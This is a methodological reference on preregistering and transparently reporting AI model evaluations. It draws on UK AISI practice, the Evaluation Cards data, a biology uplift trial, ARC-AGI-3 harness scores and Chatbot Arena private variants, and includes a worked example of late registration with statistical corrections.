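The same centre worked with Scale AI on DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions that could serve harmless or harmful purposes. Scale told FedScoop that it had withheld the data so that models would not have seen the questions before. Withholding the questions prevents developers from tuning a model on the test, which a registered plan can't do by itself. But Scale or the government could still try several graders, so they would need to settle their own choices in advance.

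### How the UK AI Security Institute plans its tests

The UK AI Security Institute developed a form of preregistration mainly to cope with short deadlines, because a developer may give outside testers access to a model only shortly before releasing it. Staff approve the experiments and draft the report before they set up the model, a sequence that the International Network later recommended. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the Institute published before it changed its name in February 2025, describes this process.

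| Part of the plan | What the Institute settles before setting up the model |
|---|---|
| Background | The context, relevant research and models of how harm could occur |
| Methodology | The tasks, baselines, scoring rules, analysis and presentation of results |
| Elicitation | The protocol or guidelines for tuning prompts and tools |
| Results | The general form of the claims and headline statements |

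The Institute leaves the final prompts, tool setup and model settings out of the preregistration because staff have to find them by experimenting with the model. This is sensible for a test of dangerous abilities, where a prompt chosen in advance might badly understate what the model can do. But it also leaves open some of the choices that can change a score most. The Institute limits this problem by using separate tasks for elicitation and for testing.

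Drafting the report early is particularly useful. An evaluator might write, "The model solved __% of the tasks, compared with __% for human experts," and fill in the numbers later. Because the draft already names human experts, she can't easily replace them with a weaker group if the model does badly. She would be less constrained by a draft that only said she would report "notable strengths and weaknesses".

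The Institute gives three reasons for preregistering: agreement within the team about what the report will look like, less uncertainty and work during testing, and enough time for proper review. Preventing biased analysis isn't one of them. The plan could still reduce bias, but staff who write it to organise their work may leave out details an outsider would want to check. The Institute describes review by its research directors and external advisers but doesn't mention filing the plan publicly. Outsiders therefore can't compare the plan with the report unless the Institute publishes both.

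Evaluators may also know more about the model than "before testing" suggests. UK AISI wants developers to share their internal results to help it calibrate its own tests, and was considering doing most of its testing on a similar model available earlier. Both are reasonable ways to save time, but they give evaluators early results, which can influence when they stop debugging. A plan should therefore record which developer results the evaluators had seen and when.

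The Institute also suggests that developers promise not to log its tests, because a developer that had the questions might train its next model on them. But this makes the Institute's work harder to verify, since a provider's log is one of the few ways for an evaluator to show that she didn't run the test before registering. She could keep the questions secret and still have this evidence if an independent party held the log, or if the provider recorded only the time and model version of each request. The second option would show whether she had used the model before the plan's date, but not whether those requests contained test items.

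The Institute was also piloting a staged process, in which quick automated tests come first and worrying or surprising results trigger more intensive ones.

| Stage | What evaluators do | Testing time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Light | Run automated tests across many areas | A few days |
| 2. Standard | Tune the model by hand, read examples closely and bring in some experts | 1–2 weeks |
| 3. Elevated | Have experts probe the model in depth, sometimes with uplift studies | Several weeks |

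This is a form of planned revision, since a rule written beforehand sets how evaluators respond to early results. It saves effort but checks high scores more thoroughly than low ones. If a faulty harness gives a dangerous model a low score at the first stage, evaluators may not examine the model further. The Institute recognises that its quick tests could miss dangerous abilities and calls it an open question how well one stage can be a proxy for the next. Evaluators could estimate the size of the problem by sending a random sample of unremarkable results to the second stage.

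At the time, the Institute also hadn't finished defining what would count as a worrying result. Its stated long-term goal was to have a set of tests for each dangerous ability and to specify in advance which results would put a model over the threshold. Until staff do this, they can register the test and the analysis but still have to judge afterwards what the score means.

### An empty field in 635 benchmark records

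Preregistration appears to be almost absent from public benchmark records. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents an online tool that combines information about AI tests from many sources. Its records have a field for a link to a preregistration, but the field was filled in for none of the 635 benchmarks.

The researchers first reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice, chosen from 748 candidates, and coded 730 recommendations. They sorted these into a framework with five stages, from design to publication. Preregistration appears in the design stage, and the next stage includes the protocol, pilots and held-out data. So the evaluation literature recommends planning in advance. They also preregistered their own review.

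They then filled the tool's records from three existing sources:

- **Evaluation runs.** A community repository called Every Eval Ever supplied scores and settings, using software that converts the output of common testing programs. Leaderboards and direct contributions supplied more results.
- **Benchmarks.** A program that reads documentation and research papers supplied descriptions of what each benchmark tests and how.
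- **Models.** Public catalogues supplied details such as release dates and sizes.

Because the sources use different names for the same model or benchmark, the researchers matched the names before combining the records. The collection covers 5,816 models and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. It overrepresents English-language benchmarks and leading models.

Finding no plans in 635 records would suggest that fewer than about 0.5% of benchmarks had one (the upper 95% limit is roughly 3/635), but only if the records were a random sample and the field reliably captured every plan. The field is far from reliably capturing every plan, for several reasons.

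A benchmark's record may be the wrong place to look for a preregistration, because evaluators usually register a study of particular models, and several teams can use the same benchmark with different plans. A plan to compare two models on 500 programming tasks, for example, belongs to that comparison. The benchmark's record could list no registrations even if every team that used it had registered a plan.

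The information also has to reach the database, so a field can be empty just because nobody supplied it. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description from the program that reads documentation. Besides the preregistration link, Reuel and colleagues single out one field as completely empty, the one that shows whether a model or benchmark is still maintained. That field depends on voluntary disclosure, and nobody had filled it in, although some of these benchmarks are certainly still in use.

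Some plans are also private. The UK Institute describes its internal plans but gives no public link that a database could collect. Reuel and colleagues built the tool around information in published documents, and left pilots, commitments made before a run and changes made during it to separate systems such as preregistration registries. They thought requiring evaluators to enter unpublished details would discourage people from using the tool.

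Someone who consults this large collection of scores will find no plan to compare them with, which is a serious problem for readers even if evaluators have private plans. Some AI evaluators may still preregister. To estimate how common preregistration is, researchers would need to sample evaluation reports, search the registries for matching plans and ask the evaluators about private ones.

### Settings missing from published scores

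Readers often lack much simpler information. Reuel and colleagues checked whether each result came with the few settings needed to attempt the test again. They counted each combination of model, benchmark and metric once, for a total of 50,461.

| What they checked | Share of combinations with the information missing |
|---|---|
| At least one of the minimum settings | 96.5% |
| Maximum length of the model's output | 95.6% |
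| Temperature, which controls randomness in the output | 93.9% |
| Evaluation plan and limits, for tests of AI agents | 100% |

The "evaluation plan" in the last row is one of the details needed to repeat an agent test, so its absence doesn't show whether anyone preregistered the evaluation. Still, these gaps make changes hard to detect. Suppose a developer first limits a model's answers to 2,000 tokens, sees a poor score, and raises the limit to 20,000. The change may be justified because the first limit cut off the model's reasoning. But if the developer publishes both scores without the limits, readers may think the model itself improved.

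Records of developers' own results contained an average of 0.0% of the basic settings, compared with 16.6% for outside parties' results. This comparison covers 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark for which both the developer and an outside party had published results. Part of the gap may come from how the data were collected. Testing programs record settings automatically, so results converted from their output are likely to include them. A developer may have given the same settings in a footnote that was not entered in the database.

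The missing settings matter most when nobody else has tested the model. Of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had a score from only one party. Developer-only results were most common for tests of agents (15.1%) and general ability (12.5%), and least common for safety tests (0.8%). The low share for safety tests is somewhat reassuring, but agent tests also have the most settings to adjust.

In 94 of 181 groups of scores that different organisations had reported for the same measure, the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. This doesn't prove that anyone chose settings to suit a purpose. The threshold ignores chance variation, which can be large on a short test. If a model has an independent 70% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, two runs will differ by more than 5 percentage points roughly 40% of the time. Readers could use the settings to check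 whether the two organisations had run the same test, and the number of items to estimate how much of the difference was due to chance.

Developers know what they ran and could provide this information in their system cards. But even a complete table of settings would leave out discarded runs, and Carro and colleagues found very little in recent cards about whether developers had run other tests.

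### A biology trial with a null primary result

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) shows how researchers can report an interesting late analysis without letting it replace the planned one. The preregistered trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without language models. Both groups could use the internet, and both attempted a series of laboratory tasks that represented steps in making a virus from genetic material.

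The primary outcome was whether a participant completed the core series of tasks. In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group without it. The difference was far from statistically significant.

However, the group with AI had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was significant either. After seeing the data, the researchers combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the results were compatible with AI reducing people's chance of success or more than doubling it.

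The researchers reported the null result as the answer to their main question and labelled the estimate of 1.4 as post hoc. Another team could reasonably have led with the 1.4 estimate, because so few people finished the whole series that the primary outcome was not very informative, and combining the tasks used far more of the data. But a reader who saw only "AI increased success by 40%" wouldn't know that the planned measure had shown no benefit.

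Reporting only the primary result could also have misled readers into taking it as proof that AI doesn't help. With nine successes in total, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points in favour of the group without AI to about 6 points in favour of the group with it. A 6-point advantage would mean AI had nearly doubled the completion rate. The preregistration shows which question the researchers set out to answer, but it doesn't make an estimate based on so few successes more precise.

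The late analysis is most useful for planning the next trial. Researchers could choose success across individual tasks as the primary outcome, register the statistical model, and recruit enough people to detect an effect of 1.4. They would also want newer models, since these participants had the ones available in mid-2025. If the effect appeared again, readers would have much more reason to believe it.

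### Two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026. The test consists of small game-like environments in which an AI system has to work out the rules by acting. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context, meaning the information it can draw on at each step.

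The gain of 37.2 percentage points comes from how the model was run, not from progress over time, since both results appeared on the same day. ARC Prize treats the standard result as the one to compare with other companies' models. OpenAI said the model had saturated the test, which fits only the higher score.

Each figure is useful for a different purpose. A researcher comparing models should give them all the same harness, or at least make a similar effort to find a good one for each. Someone measuring what OpenAI's complete system can do should let it use the company's own features. The higher score is also more relevant to safety if people outside the company can use those features, because they won't limit themselves to a standard harness.

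The danger is that a developer can choose which result to report after seeing both. If it planned to report the standard result but switched when the other was higher, readers would need to know. ARC Prize largely avoided this problem by publishing both results and explaining the difference. A reader who distrusts one harness can use the result from the other, without needing to know which score the evaluators preferred beforehand.

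Two published results still aren't a full list of attempts, but luck in choosing the harness can't account for much of a 37-point gap.

### Private variants on a public leaderboard

The leaderboard then called Chatbot Arena had a version of the same problem in which readers couldn't see most of the attempts. Visitors asked a question and voted for the better of two unnamed models' answers, and the site turned the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few developers had been able to test many unreleased variants and reveal only the ones they wanted. The paper identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested before it released Llama 4.

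A developer may legitimately test variants to find out which one people prefer and then release it. Customers benefit if the winning variant really is better, but some of its lead will be luck, because ratings depend on which questions visitors ask and how they vote. Singh and colleagues found that even identical copies of a model could receive different ratings.

If 27 equally good variants each had a rating with a standard error of 10 points, and the errors were independent, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. A developer that tested only one model would not get this advantage.

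The usual remedy is to retest the winning variant. The leaderboard could discard the votes that helped a developer choose its variant and calculate the public rating from new votes. That would remove the advantage from lucky early votes, provided the developer released exactly the variant it had tested. But a developer that tested 27 variants would still have an advantage, because it has learned a lot about what the site's visitors like.

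Singh and colleagues also wanted the operators to limit the number of private variants and forbid developers to withdraw scores. In their 2025 response, the operators were willing to change how they choose which models visitors see, but they rejected publishing scores for unreleased models, arguing that outsiders couldn't test those models. This is a fair reason to keep an unreleased model out of the ranking, but a poor reason to hide how many variants the developer tried. The operators could publish that number beside the released model's rating without naming or scoring the other variants.

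## How to register and report an evaluation already under way

An evaluator can report how many prompts or harnesses she tried before choosing one. An evaluation already under way usually also has tasks on which nobody has run the model yet. If she fixes her choices before running the model on those tasks, the results give a fair estimate of how well her chosen setup works.

The procedure below is original to this reference, though most of its parts come from the researchers and guidance discussed in earlier sections. Nobody has tested the full procedure.

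### Seven steps

1. Stop running the model and save every log, including logs of crashed runs and abandoned prompts. Keep a copy where nobody on the team can edit it. If runs continue while she writes the plan, new scores will keep giving her reasons to change it.
2. List every run of the model on these tasks by anyone on the team, with the date, model version, prompt, harness, number of tasks and score. Note who saw each score, who read transcripts and who only heard about the result. Add any published scores that team members had read. If some runs left no log, give a rough count and say that it is rough.
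3. Freeze the choices that are still open, from the model version to the rule for timeouts. If anyone can download the model, Vaccaro recommends recording a fingerprint of the exact weights and the method used to compress them, if any. The pass threshold needs a reason that doesn't depend on the early scores.
4. Separate the tasks into seen and unseen. A task is seen if anyone on the team has read the model's answer or knows the mark. Near-duplicates of a seen task belong with it, since a prompt tuned on one will probably help with the other.
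5. File a dated plan that calls itself late in its title and includes the list from step 2. A timestamp can prove the date of the plan, but not that the list is complete.
6. Run the plan once on the unseen tasks. Rehearse on seen tasks first, so that faults in the harness show up where fixing them does no harm.
7. Report the early scores and the new score separately, with every deviation from the plan.

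### Six prompts on 120 tasks

In this invented case, an evaluator has 400 programming tasks and wants to know whether a new model solves more of them than professional programmers do. In a study published the year before, programmers solved 50% within the same time limit. She drew 120 tasks at random, tried six prompts on them, and then realised she had no plan.

She stopped, saved her logs and asked her two colleagues what they had run or seen. One had tried a few tasks in a chat window.

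| Run | Tasks | Solved | Who saw the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window, no fixed prompt | About 5 of the 120 | No record | Second colleague |
| Prompt 1 | 120 | 58 (48%) | Evaluator, first colleague |
| Prompt 2 | 120 | 61 (51%) | Evaluator, first colleague |
| Prompt 3 | 120 | 55 (46%) | Evaluator, first colleague |
| Prompt 4 | 120 | 67 (56%) | Evaluator, first colleague |
| Prompt 5 | 120 | 60 (50%) | Evaluator, first colleague |
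| Prompt 6 | 120 | 63 (53%) | Evaluator, first colleague |

The model's apparent lead over the programmers with prompt 4 could be the result of picking the highest of six noisy scores. If every prompt had a true success rate of 50%, each score would have a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 120), or 4.6 percentage points. The highest of six independent scores is on average 1.27 standard errors above the true rate, so the best score would average about 55.8%, almost exactly what she saw. There would be a slightly better than even chance that at least one prompt would solve 67 tasks or more.

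Scores on the same tasks aren't independent, though. If their correlation is r, the average inflation is multiplied by √(1 − r). With a correlation of 0.5, the best of six would average 54.1%. She doesn't know the true correlation, and prompt 4 may really be better than the others, so she can't just subtract a few points from its score. If she runs it on new tasks, she doesn't have to guess how much to subtract.

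### The plan for the other 280 tasks

She chooses prompt 4 and freezes the model version, harness and grading script. The model gets one attempt at each task, and a missing answer counts as a failure. Each task comes from a different software project, so she has no near-duplicates to move. She drew the first 120 tasks at random, so the other 280 should be about as difficult. If she had taken the first 120 from a file sorted from easy to hard, the score would have fallen on the rest even if luck had not raised prompt 4's early score.

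Baldwin and colleagues recommend registering how to interpret each possible result, which also works for studies without a hypothesis. On 280 tasks, the standard error is 3.0 points if the true rate is 50%. With a two-sided test at the 5% level, she registers these conclusions:

| Solved, out of 280 | Registered conclusion |
|---|---|
| 157 or more (at least 56.1%) | The model does better than the programmers |
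| 124 to 156 | The test doesn't settle the question |
| 123 or fewer (at most 43.9%) | The model does worse than the programmers |

Before filing, she calculates how likely the test is to detect a real advantage. The model has about a 92% chance of solving at least 157 tasks if its true rate is 60%, but only about an even chance if its true rate is 56%. She can still go ahead, but an inconclusive result will be weak evidence against a small advantage, and she should say so in the plan before she knows the score.

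She could also run the other five prompts on the 280 tasks to find out whether prompt 4 is really the best, but then the plan has to name prompt 4 as the main test. Otherwise she could again pick the highest of six scores.

### A favourable and an unfavourable result

Suppose the model solves 165 of the 280 tasks, or 58.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of 53% to 65%. She can report that it did better than the programmers. The early search can't explain this result, because luck on the first 120 tasks doesn't help the model with the others. But she has shown this for only one prompt and one harness. The other five prompts averaged 49.5% on the early tasks, so someone who writes a prompt without testing it may get a worse result.

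Now suppose it solves only 146, or 52.1%, with an interval of 46% to 58%. The registered conclusion is that the test doesn't settle the question. The score is 3.7 points below the early one, and chance could have raised prompt 4's early score or lowered the model's score on the new tasks. She shouldn't report that the model is no better than the programmers, since a true rate of 56% is also within the interval.

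She would be more tempted to depart from the plan after a near miss, such as the model solving 154 of the 280 tasks (55.0%), three short of the registered cut-off. Adding the 67 early successes would give her 221 out of 400, which would count as significant if all 400 results came from a single planned run. But those 67 successes are the best of six attempts, so pooling would bring back the luck that she ran the new test to remove. Trying another prompt on the same 280 tasks would have a similar effect, because she would then be tuning on them.

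### What the evaluator publishes

This is a model disclosure statement for the favourable result. The wording is this reference's own.

> We registered this evaluation after seeing early results. From 2 to 4 March, before we had a plan, we ran the model with six prompts on 120 tasks drawn at random from the test's 400. It solved 58, 61, 55, 67, 60 and 63 of them. Two of the three people on our team saw these scores and read some of the transcripts. The third tried about five of the same 120 tasks in a chat window and kept no record. We knew of no published score for this model on this test. On 6 March we filed a plan that fixed the model version, the prompt (number 4, which had scored highest), the harness, the grading script and the rule for drawing a conclusion. Our 50% threshold is the success rate of professional programmers in a study published before we began. To our knowledge, nobody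 on our team had run any version of this model on the other 280 tasks. On 11 March we ran the plan on those tasks, and the model solved 165 of them (58.9%, 95% interval 53% to 65%). This is our confirmatory result. The scores on the first 120 tasks are exploratory, and we did not combine them with it. The table below lists every change we made to the plan. We have published the logs of all recorded runs, including those with the five prompts we dropped.

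She can write nearly all of this before the run, with blanks for the result and the changes. That makes it harder to leave out the six prompts if the result is good, or to dwell on them if it is bad.

She made two changes to the plan and added one analysis.

| Plan | What she did | Why, and what she had seen | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run on 9 March | Ran on 11 March | The provider had an outage. She had seen no new scores. | Unknown, but the provider still listed the same model version |
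| Count missing answers as failures | Reran four tasks | A software package had failed to install. She had seen the error messages but no marks. | 163 solved without the reruns (58.2%), 165 with them (58.9%) |
| Mark answers with the registered script | Also marked them with a more lenient script | The registered script rejected some answers over a file name. She had seen the total and read the failures. | 168 solved (60.0%), which she reports as exploratory |

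None of these changes affects the conclusion, since the model passed the cut-off of 157 in every version. She keeps the registered script for the main result because she noticed the file-name problem while looking into why answers had failed. Before relying on the 60.0%, she would also have to check a sample of the successes.

### Checking the score during the run

Tests of AI agents can be expensive, and the evaluator may want to stop early if the answer becomes clear. Checking the results repeatedly makes a false positive more likely, as *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) showed for medical trials. Pocock's figures are for equally spaced checks that each use all the data collected so far.

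| Number of checks | False positives if each check uses the 5% level | Level per check that restores 5% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

Five checks give fewer false positives than five independent tests (23%) because each check includes the data from earlier ones.

A Pocock boundary uses the same stricter significance level at every check. Pocock tried it on data from a lymphoma trial comparing two drug combinations, as if the investigators had planned five analyses, which sets the level at 1.58%. By the last analysis, tumours had shrunk enough to count as a response in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other. The p-value was below 5% but above 1.58%, so he called the difference interesting but inconclusive.

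If the evaluator checks after every 56 tasks, she has five checks in all. She could stop at the first check only if the model had solved at least 38 of the 56 tasks (68%). At the last check, the model would need to have solved 161 of the 280 tasks, instead of the 157 required without earlier checks. That is a small increase in exchange for the chance to stop early, but she has to fix the number of checks in the plan.

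Other boundaries save most of the allowance for the end. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, compare boundaries for five analyses. The Peto boundary requires p < 0.001 at the first four and p < 0.05 at the last. The O'Brien-Fleming boundary is also very strict at first and ends with a threshold of about 0.04. Either would suit an evaluator who expects to finish the run and wants to stop early only for an overwhelming result.

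She may not be able to check exactly when planned, for example because a batch finishes overnight. The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* explains alpha spending, in which researchers fix in advance how much of the 5% they may use by each stage of data collection. They can then change the number and timing of the checks, as long as the results don't influence when they look. An evaluator who checks early because the last few tasks went well breaks this condition. In clinical trials, an independent board usually reviews the interim results. Here, a script could do the check and show her only whether to continue.

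Anytime-valid methods let an evaluator check the results as often as she likes. One of them uses a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the alternative hypothesis predicts the data than the null hypothesis does. According to *Accumulation Bias in meta-analysis*, if researchers reject the null only when the ratio exceeds 1/α, the chance that they ever reject a true null is at most α. At the 5% level, the ratio has to exceed 20.

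In this case, she could compare a true rate of 60% with one of 50%. The ratio starts at 1. She multiplies it by 1.2 (0.6/0.5) for each task the model solves and by 0.8 (0.4/0.5) for each one it fails. If the true rate is 60%, the ratio will pass 20 after about 150 tasks on average. The test is stricter because she can look at any time. If the ratio hadn't passed 20 earlier, the model would need 162 successes by the end of the run, compared with 155 for a single one-sided test at the same level.

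These corrections apply to repeated checks of one fixed prompt. She has already tried six prompts without deciding beforehand when to stop, so none of the corrections accounts for that search.

### Other sources of a fair test

Held-out tasks are usually the easiest solution, but they share the weaknesses of the tasks she has seen. Baldwin and colleagues advise repeating a finding on an independent sample even after it replicates on held-out data, because both sets of data come from the same source. If the model's developer accidentally trained it on all 400 tasks, for instance, the score on the 280 unseen tasks would also be too high. For researchers who haven't started, Baldwin and colleagues suggest exploring about 35% of the data and having an independent data manager make the split.

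Newly written tasks avoid the leak, provided the writer keeps them private. The evaluator shouldn't write them herself, because she has read the model's failures and might avoid or favour similar problems without noticing. Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, describes a procedure that an outsider could run. In his example, a regulator does the following:

1. It builds new tests based on the ones the developer has already run.
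2. It puts the developer in a monitored setting where the developer can't run the new tests on the model.
3. It describes the tests in detail and asks whether the model will succeed at each task.
4. It compares the predictions with the model's actual results.

A developer that predicts new evaluation results little better than chance probably doesn't understand how far its earlier results generalise. Chan isn't sure that making these predictions is worthwhile, since people may be unable to predict such results at all, and a developer could run more tests instead. But an evaluator who has already seen scores needs the new results anyway, and writing down a prediction first takes her very little effort.

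New tasks may be easier or harder than the old ones, which matters if she wants to compare the score with the programmers' 50%. She could run an older model on both sets to estimate the difference in difficulty, or pay programmers to attempt the new tasks.

A later model gives a fair test of some claims, as Thomas and colleagues proposed. If she thinks prompt 4 works better than prompt 1, she can register that prediction and test it on the next release. But this won't tell her whether the current model beats the programmers, because the new results would apply only to the later model.

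Her question involves only one model, so hiding model names, as in the blinded comparison described earlier, does not help answer it. Hiding names can help her compare two models, but it works poorly on tasks she has seen, because she may recognise the model that solved 67 of the first 120.

An independent evaluator can choose the remaining settings without knowing the early scores, so she should get the tasks and the question but not the table of six results. If she also gets prompt 4, she can test it fairly on unseen tasks, although she won't know whether another prompt would have done better. She is less independent if the developer pays her or approves the report. A developer could also hire three evaluators and publish only the most favourable report, unless each evaluator publicly registers the assignment before starting.

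### Reusing the same held-out tasks

An evaluator who expects to test many prompts may not be able to find new tasks for each one. If she keeps testing prompts on the same held-out set, she will gradually tune her choices to it.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 20,000 records with 10,000 variables each and gave every record one of two labels at random, so no method could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. They used half the records as a training set and half as a holdout. A simulated analyst picked the variables that seemed to predict the label in both halves and combined 500 of them into one rule. On the holdout, the rule appeared to be over 63% accurate.

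They propose a reusable holdout, which limits what the analyst learns from each check. In an AI evaluation, their algorithm, Thresholdout, would work like this:

1. The evaluator can use the tuning tasks freely, but only a program can read the results on the held-out tasks.
2. She submits a prompt, and the program calculates its average score on each set.
3. If the two averages are close, the program returns the tuning score, which she already knows. She learns only that it holds up.
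4. If they differ by more than a threshold, the program returns the held-out score with some random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. The threshold also contains noise, so she can't work out exactly where it lies.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented overfitting and reported accuracy to within about 4 points, the threshold Dwork and colleagues had set.

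The method needs far more tasks than most AI tests have. Its guarantee requires, among other conditions, a holdout of at least ln(6/β)/τ² tasks, where τ is the largest acceptable error and β is the risk of exceeding it. For an error of 5 points and a risk of 5%, that is about 1,900 tasks, and a larger budget can raise the requirement. Estimating the score of one fixed prompt to within 5 points with 95% confidence takes only about 385. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their experiment than their proof requires, but they also had 10,000 held-out records.

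The evaluator with 280 unseen tasks should therefore use them only once. A developer with tens of thousands of items might find the reusable holdout practical, especially for routine tests during training. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes a variant that returns only yes or no, for researchers who explore one dataset freely and want to confirm a finding on another before publishing it.

### When no unseen tasks are left

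Suppose the evaluator had tried all six prompts on all 400 tasks. Each score would have a standard error of 2.5 points, and if the results were independent, the best of six equally good prompts would score 3.2 points too high on average. Filing a plan now would not remove this bias, because she already knows every score.

If she can't get new tasks, she should publish the results for all six prompts and call them exploratory. Vaccaro asks the same of unregistered work in general. The average of the six scores is useful because she didn't select it, but it measures how the model does with a typical prompt rather than the best one.

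She can also make the test stricter with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. For six prompts, that gives 0.83%. The best prompt would then have to solve at least 227 of the 400 tasks (56.8%), compared with about 220 for a single planned test. The correction accounts for the six prompts she tried, but not for a seventh she would have tried if the first six had disappointed her, or for changes she made to the grader along the way.

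Sometimes a decision can't wait for new tasks. If the same 400 tasks measured a dangerous ability and the developer planned to release the model next week, she should report the highest score at once, say that it is the best of six, and let the developer add safeguards based on that score. She could ask someone to write new tasks in the meantime.

### When the tasks are hazardous

Some tasks, such as questions about making a chemical weapon, are too dangerous to publish. The evaluator shouldn't upload them to a public registry even as a private file, because the file may become public after a few years. This reference suggests dividing the plan into a public part and a sealed one.

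In the public part of the registration, the evaluator names the model and the general subject, says how many tasks she has and hasn't seen, and lists her earlier runs. She also commits to reporting the outcome, or explaining why there is none, by a specific date. If she later drops the evaluation, readers will still know it existed.

The sealed part of the plan contains the tasks, the exact prompts and the marking rubric. The evaluator adds a random string to it, computes a hash of the result, and prints the hash in the public part. A custodian authorized to handle such material, such as a government testing institute, keeps a copy. After the run, the custodian compares the sealed plan with the logs and publishes a short statement on whether they match. The statement should also give the number of plans the evaluator filed for this model, so that she can't file several and reveal only the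 convenient one.

Readers still have to trust the custodian, and few organisations are qualified for the role. Some of those depend on developers for access to models, which gives them a reason to avoid findings that would embarrass a developer. If the score is sensitive, the evaluator may be able to publish only whether the model passed the threshold. Readers then can't tell how close the score was to the threshold, so the custodian should at least confirm whether any of the recorded deviations would have reversed the result.
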